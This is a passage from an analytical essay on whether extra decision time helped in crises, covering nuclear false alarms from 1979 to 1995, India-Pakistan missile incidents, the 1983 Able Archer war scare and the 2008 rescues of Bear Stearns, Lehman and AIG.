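On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the project a month earlier, but Russia's warning officers never received the notice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. On Russian radar, the rocket's speed, altitude and discarded parts looked like those of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine.

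The rocket was alone and flying away from Russia. However, Forden and colleagues calculated that its path crossed the route American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident missile on the rocket's path could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. If more Tridents followed from the Atlantic, they could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them.

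President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each received a briefcase for communicating about a nuclear launch. Russia's satellites showed that no missiles had left the American missile fields. They couldn't rule out an attack from submarines, which may be why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) reports both his judgement and Podvig's scepticism. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) also casts doubt on Pry's claim, citing several sources who say that officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, but his army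 was struggling in Chechnya, so he had a reason to advertise that Russia's nuclear forces were alert. Using the briefcase to follow events is also a much less serious step than ordering a launch. Russia has never released the official details, but Pry's claim seems exaggerated.

### Which explanation fits?

| Alarm | Other sensors | Relations at the time | Reported attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Showed nothing within about a minute | Strained, but no direct confrontation | A mass attack |
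| June 1980 | Showed nothing within about three minutes | Worse, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Numbers that changed at random |
| September 1983 | Radars couldn't help at first | Very tense | Five missiles |
| January 1995 | Ruled out land-based missiles only | Fairly good | One missile, flying away from Russia |

Independent sensors best explain how the two American alarms were resolved. They only partly explain the outcome in 1995, and in 1983 Petrov decided before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack.

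Low tensions sometimes helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that officers doubted the 1979 alarm from the start because tensions were low. But that can't explain Petrov's decision in 1983, when tensions were high.

An implausible attack pattern helped in the other three cases, most clearly in 1983, but it is risky to depend on. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, yet in 1995 the Russians had to consider that a single missile might be the start of an attack. The 1979 simulation was designed to look like a massive attack, so officers had to notice that it didn't match the sensor data.

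Individual judgement mattered most when sensor data were incomplete, as they were for Petrov. Officers stopped all three Cold War alarms before their heads of government had to choose a response, so we can learn little from them about what a president or general secretary would do with five minutes to decide.

These false alarms also provide little evidence that a few minutes turned a decision for war into a decision for peace. Under the credit test, somebody must first have favoured a more dangerous option. Brzezinski comes closest, but he hadn't yet called Carter, and Carter might have refused to retaliate. The minutes clearly gave officers time to check whether another sensor had detected the missiles, which they can do quickly. If one had, a president would have had no time for the kind of argument that ExComm had.

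### The same alarm in a tense week

The political setting affects how seriously a sensible officer should take an alarm, as a simple calculation shows. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack in a particular half hour and *f* the chance of a false alarm in the same half hour. If a real attack always sets off the alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is about

*a* / (*a* + *f*).

Suppose there are three serious false alarms a year, so *f* is about 1 in 5,800. In a calm period, let *a* be 1 in 10 million, which works out at roughly 0.2% a year. An alarm then has about a 0.06% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, let *a* rise to 1 in 10,000, or about 3% over a week. The same alarm now has a 37% chance of being real, even though the equipment is no worse. (Both values of *a* are invented.)

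If independent sensors would miss a real attack only once in 1,000 times and they detect nothing, the 37% probability of a real attack falls to about 0.06%. But an officer like Petrov, whose second sensor can't provide data for another 15 minutes, has only the 37% estimate and must rely on judgement.

The second sensor might also detect something real. On 15 March 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for North America. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles were found to be landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed that night, officers would have seen false numbers on their screens while their sensors detected real launches. The Stanford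 political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, thought that if a false alarm had come during Soviet tests or a serious confrontation, American officials might have launched bombers or done something worse.

Soviet officers might have detected those bombers and raised their own alert. When reporters asked a US defence official about such a chain reaction, he said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. The false radar warning during the Cuban crisis shows that people can handle a false alarm safely in a tense week, but it is only one case.

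### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan share a border, so some missiles can reach their targets in less time than the six-minute check of 1979 took. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said it detected the missile at 6:43 p.m. and that the missile crashed at 6:50 near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the country. It had no live warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

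There really was a missile, so cross-checking sensors would not have exposed this mistake. Pakistani officers needed to know what it carried and whether India had meant to fire it. A call from India could have answered both questions, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. Relations were fairly calm and no second missile followed, which gave Pakistan good reasons to wait.

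During the fighting of May 2025, India deliberately fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, near the capital. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in a television interview that July that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the BrahMos aimed at Nur Khan had a nuclear warhead. He was praising President Trump's part in ending the conflict, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Even if he was right, Pakistan may have had longer to choose a response. If enough of its nuclear forces could survive the strike, its leaders could wait to see whether the warhead was nuclear.

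## Did time matter in the Able Archer war scare of 1983?

In November 1983 NATO spent five days rehearsing a nuclear war while Soviet aircraft in East Germany stood armed and ready to take off within half an hour. Officers in the nuclear false alarms knew almost at once that something might be wrong, but in this case nobody in the White House knew they had a decision to make. American intelligence took weeks to piece together the Soviet alert, and historians still disagree about whether it brought the world close to war.

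### The exercise

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters from Turkey to England practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Staff officers exchanged messages, and few troops moved. The 1983 exercise is usually dated 7–11 November. Some documents give its start as 2 or 3 November, though Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites a US Air Force report as evidence against the earlier date.

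*The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes the script for the Able Archer exercise. Soviet forces invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then cross into West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO replies with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these fail to stop the advance, NATO launches an all-out attack.

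Soviet intelligence watched the exercise every year, but the National Security Archive counts at least four new features in 1983. A British report from March 1984, which the Archive quotes, says that NATO had substantially changed its message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had been on full alert from the start. In 1983, messages moved them up through each stage of alert, so an eavesdropper would have heard NATO taking the steps it would take before a real war. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

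### Why might Soviet officers have feared an attack?

US-Soviet relations were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in late October the United States had invaded Grenada. NATO was also about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany.

The advisory board reports that the Soviets calculated the Pershing II would cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about 8 minutes, compared with about 30 for land-based missiles launched from the United States. The calculations were probably wrong, because the missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres. No Pershing IIs had arrived by the time of the exercise, so Soviet planners were worried about a future loss of decision time.

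Project RYAN, named from the Russian for nuclear missile attack, was partly an attempt to get some of that time back. The KGB told its London office in February 1983 that NATO would need seven to ten days between deciding on a surprise attack and launching it. If spies could spot the preparations in that period, Soviet leaders would have much longer to respond than if they relied on radar. RYAN's list of warning signs included unusually full government car parks, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

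KGB offices had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. Officers in London didn't believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming material anyway, and Moscow then asked for more, which the board called a "self-reinforcing cycle". In March 1984 Moscow praised them for a report on a local blood donor campaign.

Miles thinks the board made too much of RYAN. Its computer system was still a research project in 1983, and Soviet officials didn't settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said the central decisions about the project were still to come. KGB officers were already collecting reports by then, but the blood-donor report came four months after the exercise, so it is poor evidence of what Soviet leaders were reading in November.

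### Who noticed the Soviet alert?

The alert began after dark on Wednesday 2 November 1983. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, described it in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), a memo he wrote as he retired. Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany staffed their command posts around the clock, and each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

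According to the board, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet air units also stopped all flying except reconnaissance. American intelligence missed the halt at first because it ran into a weekend and then the 7 November holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution.

| Date | What American officials learned |
|---|---|
| 4 November 1983 | Fighter-bombers in East Germany had gone on heightened alert two days earlier |
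| About 9 November 1983 | Photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air-defence alert in East Germany |
| 2 December 1983 | Soviet air units in Poland had prepared for "immediate use of nuclear weapons" |
| October 1985 | A KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky, gave a fuller account of Soviet fears |

### Did Perroots deliberate?

Perroots read the first report on the morning of 5 November, about two and a half days after the alert began, and discussed it with his air analysts. They concluded, apparently from a follow-up report, that at least one squadron was loading weapons it had never loaded before, which meant a real war load. He then told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviets were probably reacting to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots said they would watch carefully, but that there was "insufficient evidence" for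 an alert.

So he did deliberate briefly, and he seems to have identified the cause correctly. But he didn't yet know most of what would have alarmed him, including the units in Poland, the halt in flying, and Gordievsky's account of Soviet spies searching for signs of a NATO attack. If he had known what he found out later, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given".

That admission is believable because it makes him look less heroic. Miles writes that Perroots "feared the worst" in November 1983, but in the memo Perroots recalled no more tension in Europe than usual. The board praised the result and called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Six weeks before Able Archer, Petrov had seen an alarming report and judged it false. Most of the alarming reports reached Perroots too late to inform his decision.

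### What did Washington conclude in 1984?

The president's daily intelligence briefing never mentioned the exercise. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, told the board he couldn't remember hearing about it. That is hard to reconcile with Miles's claim, based on another interview with McFarlane, from 1989, that the National Security Council had deliberately kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

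In May 1984, six months after the exercise, American intelligence agencies issued their first joint estimate on whether the Soviets had feared an attack. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. As evidence, they cited that only selected air units had gone on alert and that the Soviet Union had not mobilised more widely. They thought the Soviet talk of war was propaganda, aimed mainly at discrediting American policy and encouraging peace movements abroad. An August estimate repeated the conclusion in almost the same words.

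In June, between the two estimates, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a memo with a different view from the agencies' warning specialists. Casey pointed out that the Soviets were making large sacrifices for their precautions that propaganda alone wouldn't require, such as converting tractor factories to make tanks and not sending army trucks to help with the harvest. According to McFarlane, Reagan called the events "really scary". The National Security Archive quotes Reagan as concluding that "maybe they are scared of us" and says he wanted to discuss it with the Soviets face to face.

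It's doubtful that this changed American policy much. In a 1988 interview reproduced in the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, McFarlane said that Reagan had long planned to rebuild American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second, and that the war scare wasn't the reason for the shift.

### How close was war?

The advisory board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how much. At least some Soviet forces seemed to be preparing to strike first or to hit back. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive goes further, arguing that the Soviets feared the exercise might be a planned attack and were actively preparing for one. A confidential Soviet General Staff article from February 1984, which the Archive has published, offers some support for this. It said that NATO's 1983 exercises were so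 realistic that they were difficult to tell from preparation for large-scale aggression.

Miles relies more on files from the Soviet Union's allies and on interviews with Soviet officials. East German officers knew much of the exercise script beforehand. They reported that the nuclear escalation served the purposes of the exercise and didn't reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers also listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

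The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, doesn't seem to have been worried either. It held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already a member, said the exercise never came to his attention.

Miles also goes too far in arguing that claims of a near war depend, directly or indirectly, on Gordievsky, who was spying for Britain from inside the KGB's London office. According to Perroots, Gordievsky knew nothing about the air alert, and the Americans first learned of it from their own signals intelligence. Miles explains the alert as a normal response to a large exercise, intended partly to remind Washington that Soviet forces were ready. But the board notes that Soviet commanders ordered many of the steps in secret, which makes it less likely that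 those steps were meant as a reminder.

He has a better argument, based on when the alert ended. He says it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script reached the use of nuclear weapons. Officers who expected a disguised attack would probably not have relaxed that day. The board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November, so this argument depends on the exact date.

The later testimony is hard to assess. In 1991 Sergei Akhromeev, who had been deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, said that nobody had considered war imminent and accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to improve his standing in the West. Yet the board reports that Akhromeev was quoted in 1984 as saying war was "imminent". He could have come to that view only after the exercise, but he also had reasons to play down the fear later.

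Soviet air commanders probably took real precautions because they thought an attack was possible. American intelligence reported that the chief of the Soviet Air Forces had ordered the alert in Poland, so the worry was not limited to local bases. There is very little evidence that Soviet political leaders considered attacking first. More cautiously, the State Department's history states that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than in previous years, but that the reason remains unclear.

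Newly released documents have mostly shown what Americans knew, and many of the Soviet papers that could settle the argument remain closed. The National Security Archive got the board's report declassified in 2015, after a 12-year effort. The State Department published the Perroots memo in its official history in 2021, then deleted the 15-page appendix that contained it. The Archive republished those pages in November 2025.

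### Would faster warning have helped?

American leaders had several days to act, but they didn't know about the threat, so their decision time never began. Perroots and Minter did have time to decide, and they helped by leaving American forces as they were.

Two senior CIA officials who replied to Perroots's memo in 1989 wanted commanders to get faster, more accurate warning. Without it, they wrote, another officer might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". But better information might have made such an alert more likely in 1983. American officers usually answered Soviet alerts with similar moves, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). If Perroots had known on 5 November that Soviet units in Poland were preparing to use nuclear weapons, he would have had a stronger reason to recommend an alert.

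An American alert could have looked very threatening to the Soviets. By Gordievsky's account, analysts in Moscow expected NATO to attack from an alert level called State Orange. In the exercise, American forces were simulating State Orange. If Minter had started arming real aircraft, Soviet observers would have seen the simulated alert become real, and their response might have convinced the Americans that their alert was justified.

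Faster warning would therefore have been safer only if it came with an explanation of why the Soviets might be arming their aircraft. The board complained that commanders had no such guidance. It wanted intelligence estimates to give each serious explanation, its rough probability, and the likely harm from wrongly rejecting it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts saw only a 10% chance that the Soviets were really afraid, and that an American alert had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war if they were. Raising the alert would carry a 0.5% risk of nuclear war. An estimate that gave only the most likely explanation, propaganda, would leave out this risk. A commander would still have to weigh the risk of starting a war against the risk of being unprepared for a real Soviet attack.

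If the warning had reached Reagan, he could also have shortened the exercise or sent Moscow a reassuring message. A week after the exercise ended, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. But McFarlane later recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either faking their fear or paranoid in ways the United States had to disregard. Perroots more modestly suggested moving the exercise away from the November holiday so that a halt in Soviet flying would be easier to notice.

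### The credit test

Even if the board and Jones are right about the danger, American decision time was not the reason war was avoided. Perroots had more time than he needed, so the first condition holds. But there is no sign that he ever favoured an alert, so he had no dangerous early choice to reconsider. The information that arrived later might even have made him favour an alert.

It is also uncertain whether an American alert would have led to disaster. According to a CIA report published by the Archive, Soviet doctrine had a strong bias towards striking first on a massive scale. That makes war plausible, but Soviet leaders would still have had to mistake the alert for the start of an attack. Waiting didn't improve the American decision either, and each day of the exercise prolonged the risk.

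Time may have mattered more on the Soviet side. If Soviet commanders did fear an attack, several days of listening to NATO's communications and reading reports from spies such as Rupp could have calmed them. That would meet the third condition, but nobody has shown that they initially favoured striking NATO.

If Miles is right, no war was impending, so nobody's deliberation prevented one. Perroots's advice would still have been sensible, because an American alert might have created the fear that Miles thinks Soviet leaders didn't have.

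## Did time help or hurt in the financial rescue of 2008?

In the American financial crisis of 2008, officials had to deliberate while the damage they wanted to prevent was already spreading. In March the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of cash, and the government arranged its sale over a weekend. In September officials deliberated over a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, but it still went bankrupt, as they had feared, after they decided to let it fail. A day later they lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress then took two weeks to pass a $700 billion bailout.

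### Why a run creates a deadline

Timothy Geithner ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank (the Fed) that works most closely with Wall Street. In *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*, Geithner (2008) explained to the Senate how a run can destroy a healthy bank. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so they never have enough cash to repay everybody at once. If too many people ask for their money back, the bank must sell assets quickly at low prices, and the losses can make it insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns.

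Investment banks had few ordinary depositors and borrowed much of their money through repos, short-term loans secured by bonds and other securities. They had to keep renewing these loans. The lenders held collateral worth more than the loans, so the banks expected them to keep lending. The lenders stopped anyway, for reasons that Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, calls "not entirely clear".

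An invented example shows why a lender might withdraw its money before finding out whether a bank is sound. Suppose a bank owes $1 billion to each of 90 overnight lenders. Its assets are worth $100 billion if it can keep them, but only $80 billion in a hurried sale. If all the lenders ask for their money back, the first 80 are repaid in full and the last ten get nothing. A lender who stays one more night to investigate earns about $82,000 in interest, at 3% a year, and risks $1 billion. Staying pays only if the chance of being among the last ten is below about 1 in 12,000. Collateral makes the possible loss much smaller, but the interest earned by waiting is still tiny.

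Almost everyone pulled out of Bear Stearns at once. Its available cash fell from $12.4 billion to $2 billion on 13 March, according to Christopher Cox, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised investment banks. The finance blog Calculated Risk (2008) reported his statement.

Most lenders can't withdraw money on a Saturday, so officials could use a weekend to deliberate without the run getting much worse. They had until Asian markets opened, on Sunday evening in New York.

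| Decision in 2008 | Time available | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to lend to Bear Stearns | One night, 13–14 March | Payments that Bear owed on Friday |
| Finding a buyer for Bear Stearns | One weekend, 14–16 March | Asian markets opening |
| Finding a buyer for Lehman | One weekend, 12–14 September | Asian markets opening |
| Whether AIG's board would accept a federal loan | Less than three hours, 16 September | Payments that AIG owed the next day |
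| Whether Congress would pass the bailout | 13 days, 20 September to 3 October | No fixed deadline |

### How the Fed bought Bear Stearns a weekend

On the evening of Thursday 13 March, the SEC told Geithner and other officials that Bear would have to file for bankruptcy the next morning. New York Fed staff worked through the night and sent examiners to look at Bear's books. At 5 a.m. officials agreed to lend to Bear through JPMorgan Chase. The Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC* puts the loan at $12.9 billion. Geithner said the purpose of the loan was "to get to the weekend".

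Bear's chief executive, Alan Schwartz, thought the loan had given him 28 days to find a solution. Later on Friday he learned that he had only until Sunday afternoon, according to The Tech (2008). The loan hadn't stopped the run. Rating agencies downgraded Bear that day, and its customers left faster. Geithner said that the only way to get more time would have been for the Fed to keep lending without limit while everyone else withdrew their money.

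JPMorgan was the only bank willing to buy Bear and guarantee its short-term debts. But by Sunday morning its executives had studied Bear's business and become more worried, so JPMorgan almost backed out because of the extra deliberation. The Fed saved the deal by agreeing to finance about $30 billion of Bear's assets. The parties finished just before Asian markets opened.

The lawyers had worked too fast to get everything right. Over the next week they found flaws in the agreement, including in JPMorgan's guarantee of Bear's debts. The two banks signed a corrected version on 24 March, which also gave Bear's shareholders a higher price. Even the imperfect guarantee had given lenders a reason to keep lending to Bear, so the lawyers could spend a week on details they had no time for on Sunday.

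### Six months to prepare for Lehman

After Bear Stearns, officials saw Lehman as the next investment bank likely to fail. Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's chief lawyer, pointed out in *Too Big to Fail* that Lehman then "had six months" to fix its problems. The Fed helped by starting to lend directly to investment banks in March. In June William Dudley, a senior New York Fed official, wrote in an email that without this programme Lehman might already have had a "full blown liquidity crisis" (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2010).

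Officials also knew how vulnerable Lehman was. In May they tested how it would cope with a run like the one on Bear Stearns, and found that it would be $84 billion short of cash, according to PBS's *From Bear to Lehman*. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner later saw no sign that any agency made Lehman act on the results.

Lehman did use some of the time. It raised capital, sold some of its property investments and looked for buyers, including in South Korea. It also asked to become a bank holding company, which Geithner dismissed as "gimmicky". Dudley proposed moving Lehman's worst assets into a separate company that the Fed would help to finance, but that never happened.

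The government's planning started late. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* describes how Patrick Parkinson, a Fed economist, tried in August to find out what would happen if Lehman failed. He needed to know who held derivatives contracts with Lehman, which are contracts whose value depends on other prices or events. New York Fed officials were "very reluctant" to ask for the main agreements, because people in the market could infer from the request that the officials expected Lehman to fail. Parkinson was still circulating a draft letter to Lehman in September when the run began.

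Preparing for a run is therefore hard, because the preparation can start one. Officials could have reduced this risk by asking every investment bank for the same information soon after the rescue of Bear Stearns, when such questions would have surprised nobody.

The six months may even have made Lehman's failure more likely. On 23 September Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that investors had "had time to take precautionary measures". If officials believed this beforehand, the long wait made bankruptcy look safer to them than it was. Bernanke later said he regretted the testimony because it was misleading. The Fed itself was not ready. Until Lehman filed for bankruptcy, Baxter didn't know that Lehman's London trading arm got all its funding from the parent company.

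### The Lehman weekend

Lehman's bankruptcy examiner found a New York Fed plan dated Wednesday 10 September 2008 (Valukas, 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*). The Fed would call in the heads of the big Wall Street firms with at most two hours' notice, to prevent leaks, and give them until business opened in Asia to find a way to save Lehman. Under the plan, the Fed might provide money, but officials were not to tell the firms that.

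On Friday evening Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, told the assembled executives, "Not one penny will come from the Government". Cox thought most of them took this for a bargaining position. Geithner later said that the government would have helped finance a sale if Lehman had found a willing buyer.

Bank of America dropped out on Saturday and agreed to buy another investment bank, Merrill Lynch. That left Barclays, a British bank. The Wall Street firms agreed to finance at least $20 billion of Lehman's worst assets (Baxter says about $30 billion). Officials had expected that to be the hard part. But the Fed also wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale was complete, and British rules required a shareholder vote first. The British regulator was worried about the risk to Barclays and wouldn't waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 a.m. on Monday.

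Some of the weekend was wasted. Barclays and its regulator discussed the guarantee on Saturday evening, and the regulator's chairman warned Geithner that night that a proposal would raise "significant issues". Baxter said the New York Fed didn't learn that the guarantee had become a problem until late on Sunday. An earlier answer would have given officials another day to look for alternatives, but not enough time for a shareholder vote, which Ball thinks would have taken a month or two.

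### Could the Fed have lent Lehman more time?

Officials say they wanted to save Lehman but had no legal way to do it. The law let the Fed lend to an investment bank in an emergency only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank making it. Bernanke testified in April 2010 that Lehman needed substantial capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts, and that no agency could then provide either without collateral (beSpacific). Baxter argued that a guarantee large enough to stop the run would have needed more collateral than Lehman had.

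Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks this explanation is wrong. He found that officials discussed lending to Lehman at length before the bankruptcy, but found no discussion of legal barriers under the emergency lending law. When the inquiry commission asked Bernanke how many dollars short Lehman's collateral had been, he didn't give a figure.

Ball also did the calculation himself. With realistic values, Lehman had assets of about $570 billion and debts of about the same size. But $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year, so those lenders couldn't run. If every other lender had demanded repayment immediately, Lehman would have needed

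$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion,

and it could have offered all $570 billion of its assets as collateral. Ball thinks it would really have needed about $88 billion to stay open for weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing programme accepted, so those could have lost almost a third of their value and still covered the loan.

The Fed instead limited what Lehman could borrow. It refused to lend to Lehman's London arm, and it let the New York arm pledge only assets that were on its books on Friday. From 21 September the Fed did lend to the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

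Ball argues persuasively that the Fed could have made Lehman a secured loan and that the law didn't prevent it. He blames politics and officials' failure to foresee the damage, and quotes Paulson as saying, "I can't be Mr. Bailout". The loan's likely effect is less certain. Baxter and Paulson both expected Lehman's remaining customers to leave, as Bear's did after its loan. In Ball's worst case, the Fed would have lent $455 billion, about half the value of its assets at the time. But Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley borrowed heavily from the Fed that month and survived, although they also raised new capital.

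A loan could have kept Lehman open until Barclays' shareholders voted, or let it sell off its businesses over six months, as its executives had begun planning to do on Sunday. Ball doesn't claim that Lehman would have survived permanently, but either option would probably have done less harm than an overnight bankruptcy. More time would have helped only if someone had replaced the money Lehman's lenders were withdrawing, because the run would otherwise have continued.

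### AIG and the three-hour decision

AIG had sold insurance-like guarantees on mortgage investments. As those investments lost value, its customers demanded more and more cash as security. GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011) shows that AIG's chief executive asked Geithner for access to Fed lending on 29 July. Geithner replied that this would probably set off the crisis AIG wanted to avoid. They met again on 9 September, but the chief executive said he never got the answer Geithner had promised.

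During the Lehman weekend, Fed officials mostly watched while AIG looked for private money. On Monday 15 September, after Lehman's bankruptcy, Geithner asked a group of banks to arrange a loan and told them government help was not an option. By that night he was asking them to consider a government role. On Tuesday morning Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner agreed that the Fed should lend to AIG.

AIG's directors met at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. They disliked the high interest rate and the 79.9% stake the government would take. Executives phoned the New York Fed to negotiate. In a ten-minute call, officials told them that the terms were final and that they had to answer before 8 p.m. Ten of the 11 directors voted to accept. Nobody had prepared a bankruptcy filing, so the directors had no other plan ready.

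Officials later described a "binary choice" between letting AIG fail and rescuing it completely. The Congressional Oversight Panel rejected that description in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010). It argued that officials had more options earlier but put Lehman first, which left little time to explore alternatives such as asking AIG's trading partners to accept less than full payment. The panel admitted that a private rescue might have been impossible. GAO concluded more modestly that regulators could ease the time pressure by collecting information and looking for private money sooner.

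### Two weeks in Congress

On Saturday 20 September, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets from financial firms. It would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. Many members of Congress objected, and on Monday 29 September the House rejected a longer bill by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day, about 7%. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, and the House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171.

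The Treasury's main idea was to buy bad loans from banks, but this would add to a bank's capital only if the government paid too much. For example, a bank with $100 of assets and $95 of debts has $5 of capital to absorb losses. If the government buys $10 of its bad loans at their market price, the bank has more cash and fewer loans, but still only $5 of capital. If the government instead spends the $10 on new shares in the bank, capital rises to $15. Setting a fair price for thousands of different mortgage securities would also have taken time.

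On 13 October Paulson called in the heads of the largest banks, and the next day the Treasury announced that it would buy bank shares. According to the Chicago Booth paper *Paulson's Gift*, the Treasury first invested $125 billion in the biggest commercial banks. The government also guaranteed new bank debt.

The two weeks in Congress helped make it possible for the Treasury to buy bank shares. The original three-page proposal covered only mortgages and assets based on them. The final law let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument it considered necessary for stability, which included bank shares. Congress also added oversight and released the money in stages. But Treasury staff had already listed buying shares as an alternative in a contingency plan that April, so officials could have asked for the broader power on the first day.

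Meanwhile, the crisis got worse. Regulators closed Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, on 25 September after depositors had withdrawn money for ten days. Unlike Kennedy's advisers, who had argued over Cuba in secret, members of Congress argued in public while lenders followed the debate. A lender who thought the bill might fail had a good reason to pull out money before the vote.

Mishkin (2010) argues in *Over The Cliff* that the struggle to pass the bailout was at least as important as Lehman's bankruptcy in turning a fairly mild disruption into a full crisis. He says the same of AIG's collapse and the run on the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, both on 16 September. These events came before the bailout was proposed, so Congress couldn't have prevented them by passing it faster.

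The fall in share prices on 29 September is a poor measure of the harm done by the delay. European governments were rescuing several banks at the same time, which would have frightened investors even if the House had voted yes. Share prices fell much further, by about 18%, in the week after the bill became law. Passing the bill sooner might have avoided one very bad day without stopping the panic.

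### Did the plan spread the panic?

The Stanford economist John Taylor blames the way officials presented the plan. In an interview with Big Think, he said the Treasury secretary went to Congress with two and a half pages and couldn't answer questions about them well. He thought people concluded that the government had no real policy, and called this probably the most damaging part of the episode.

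Taylor (2009), in *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses*, tested the idea by looking at when banks became afraid of lending to each other. He used the gap between the interest rate on three-month loans between banks and the expected overnight rate, which widens when banks worry that they won't be repaid. The gap widened only moderately just after Lehman failed. It widened far more after Paulson and Bernanke defended the rescue plan in Congress on 23 September, and narrowed after the government explained in mid-October how it would use the money.

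The timing fits Taylor's argument, but it also fits other explanations. Damage from Lehman's failure could have taken a week or two to spread, as funds added up their losses and customers withdrew. Markets had recovered on 19 September partly because investors had heard that a rescue was coming, so their recovery isn't good evidence that the failure was harmless. The improvement in October came when the government offered banks capital and guarantees as well as an explanation. Taylor is probably right that the short, vague proposal made things worse, though he can't separate its effect from the other events of that month.

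If he is right, extra time would have been more useful before 20 September than after it. Officials could have worked out the details in private and then asked Congress for a quick vote. Instead, they released the proposal in a hurry, and Congress had to do much of the deliberating afterwards, while lenders watched.

### What was the rescue worth?

The best-known estimate of the October plan's value changed a great deal in its first year. In a preliminary draft, Veronesi and Zingales (2008), in *Paulson's Gift*, found that it had raised the value of claims on the banks by $109 billion but cost taxpayers $112–135 billion, so it created no value in the banking sector. By the final version, Veronesi and Zingales (2010), in *Paulson's gift*, put the gain at $130 billion and the cost at $21–44 billion. The net benefit was therefore between

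$130 billion − $44 billion = $86 billion

and

$130 billion − $21 billion = $109 billion.

"Paulson's Gift" attributes the rescue's benefit to a lower chance of bankruptcy, and estimates that bankruptcy would destroy 22% of a bank's value. Much of the gain went to bondholders of the three former investment banks. Luigi Zingales, who co-wrote the paper, thought the terms were very generous to the banks and would have preferred converting some of their debt into shares.

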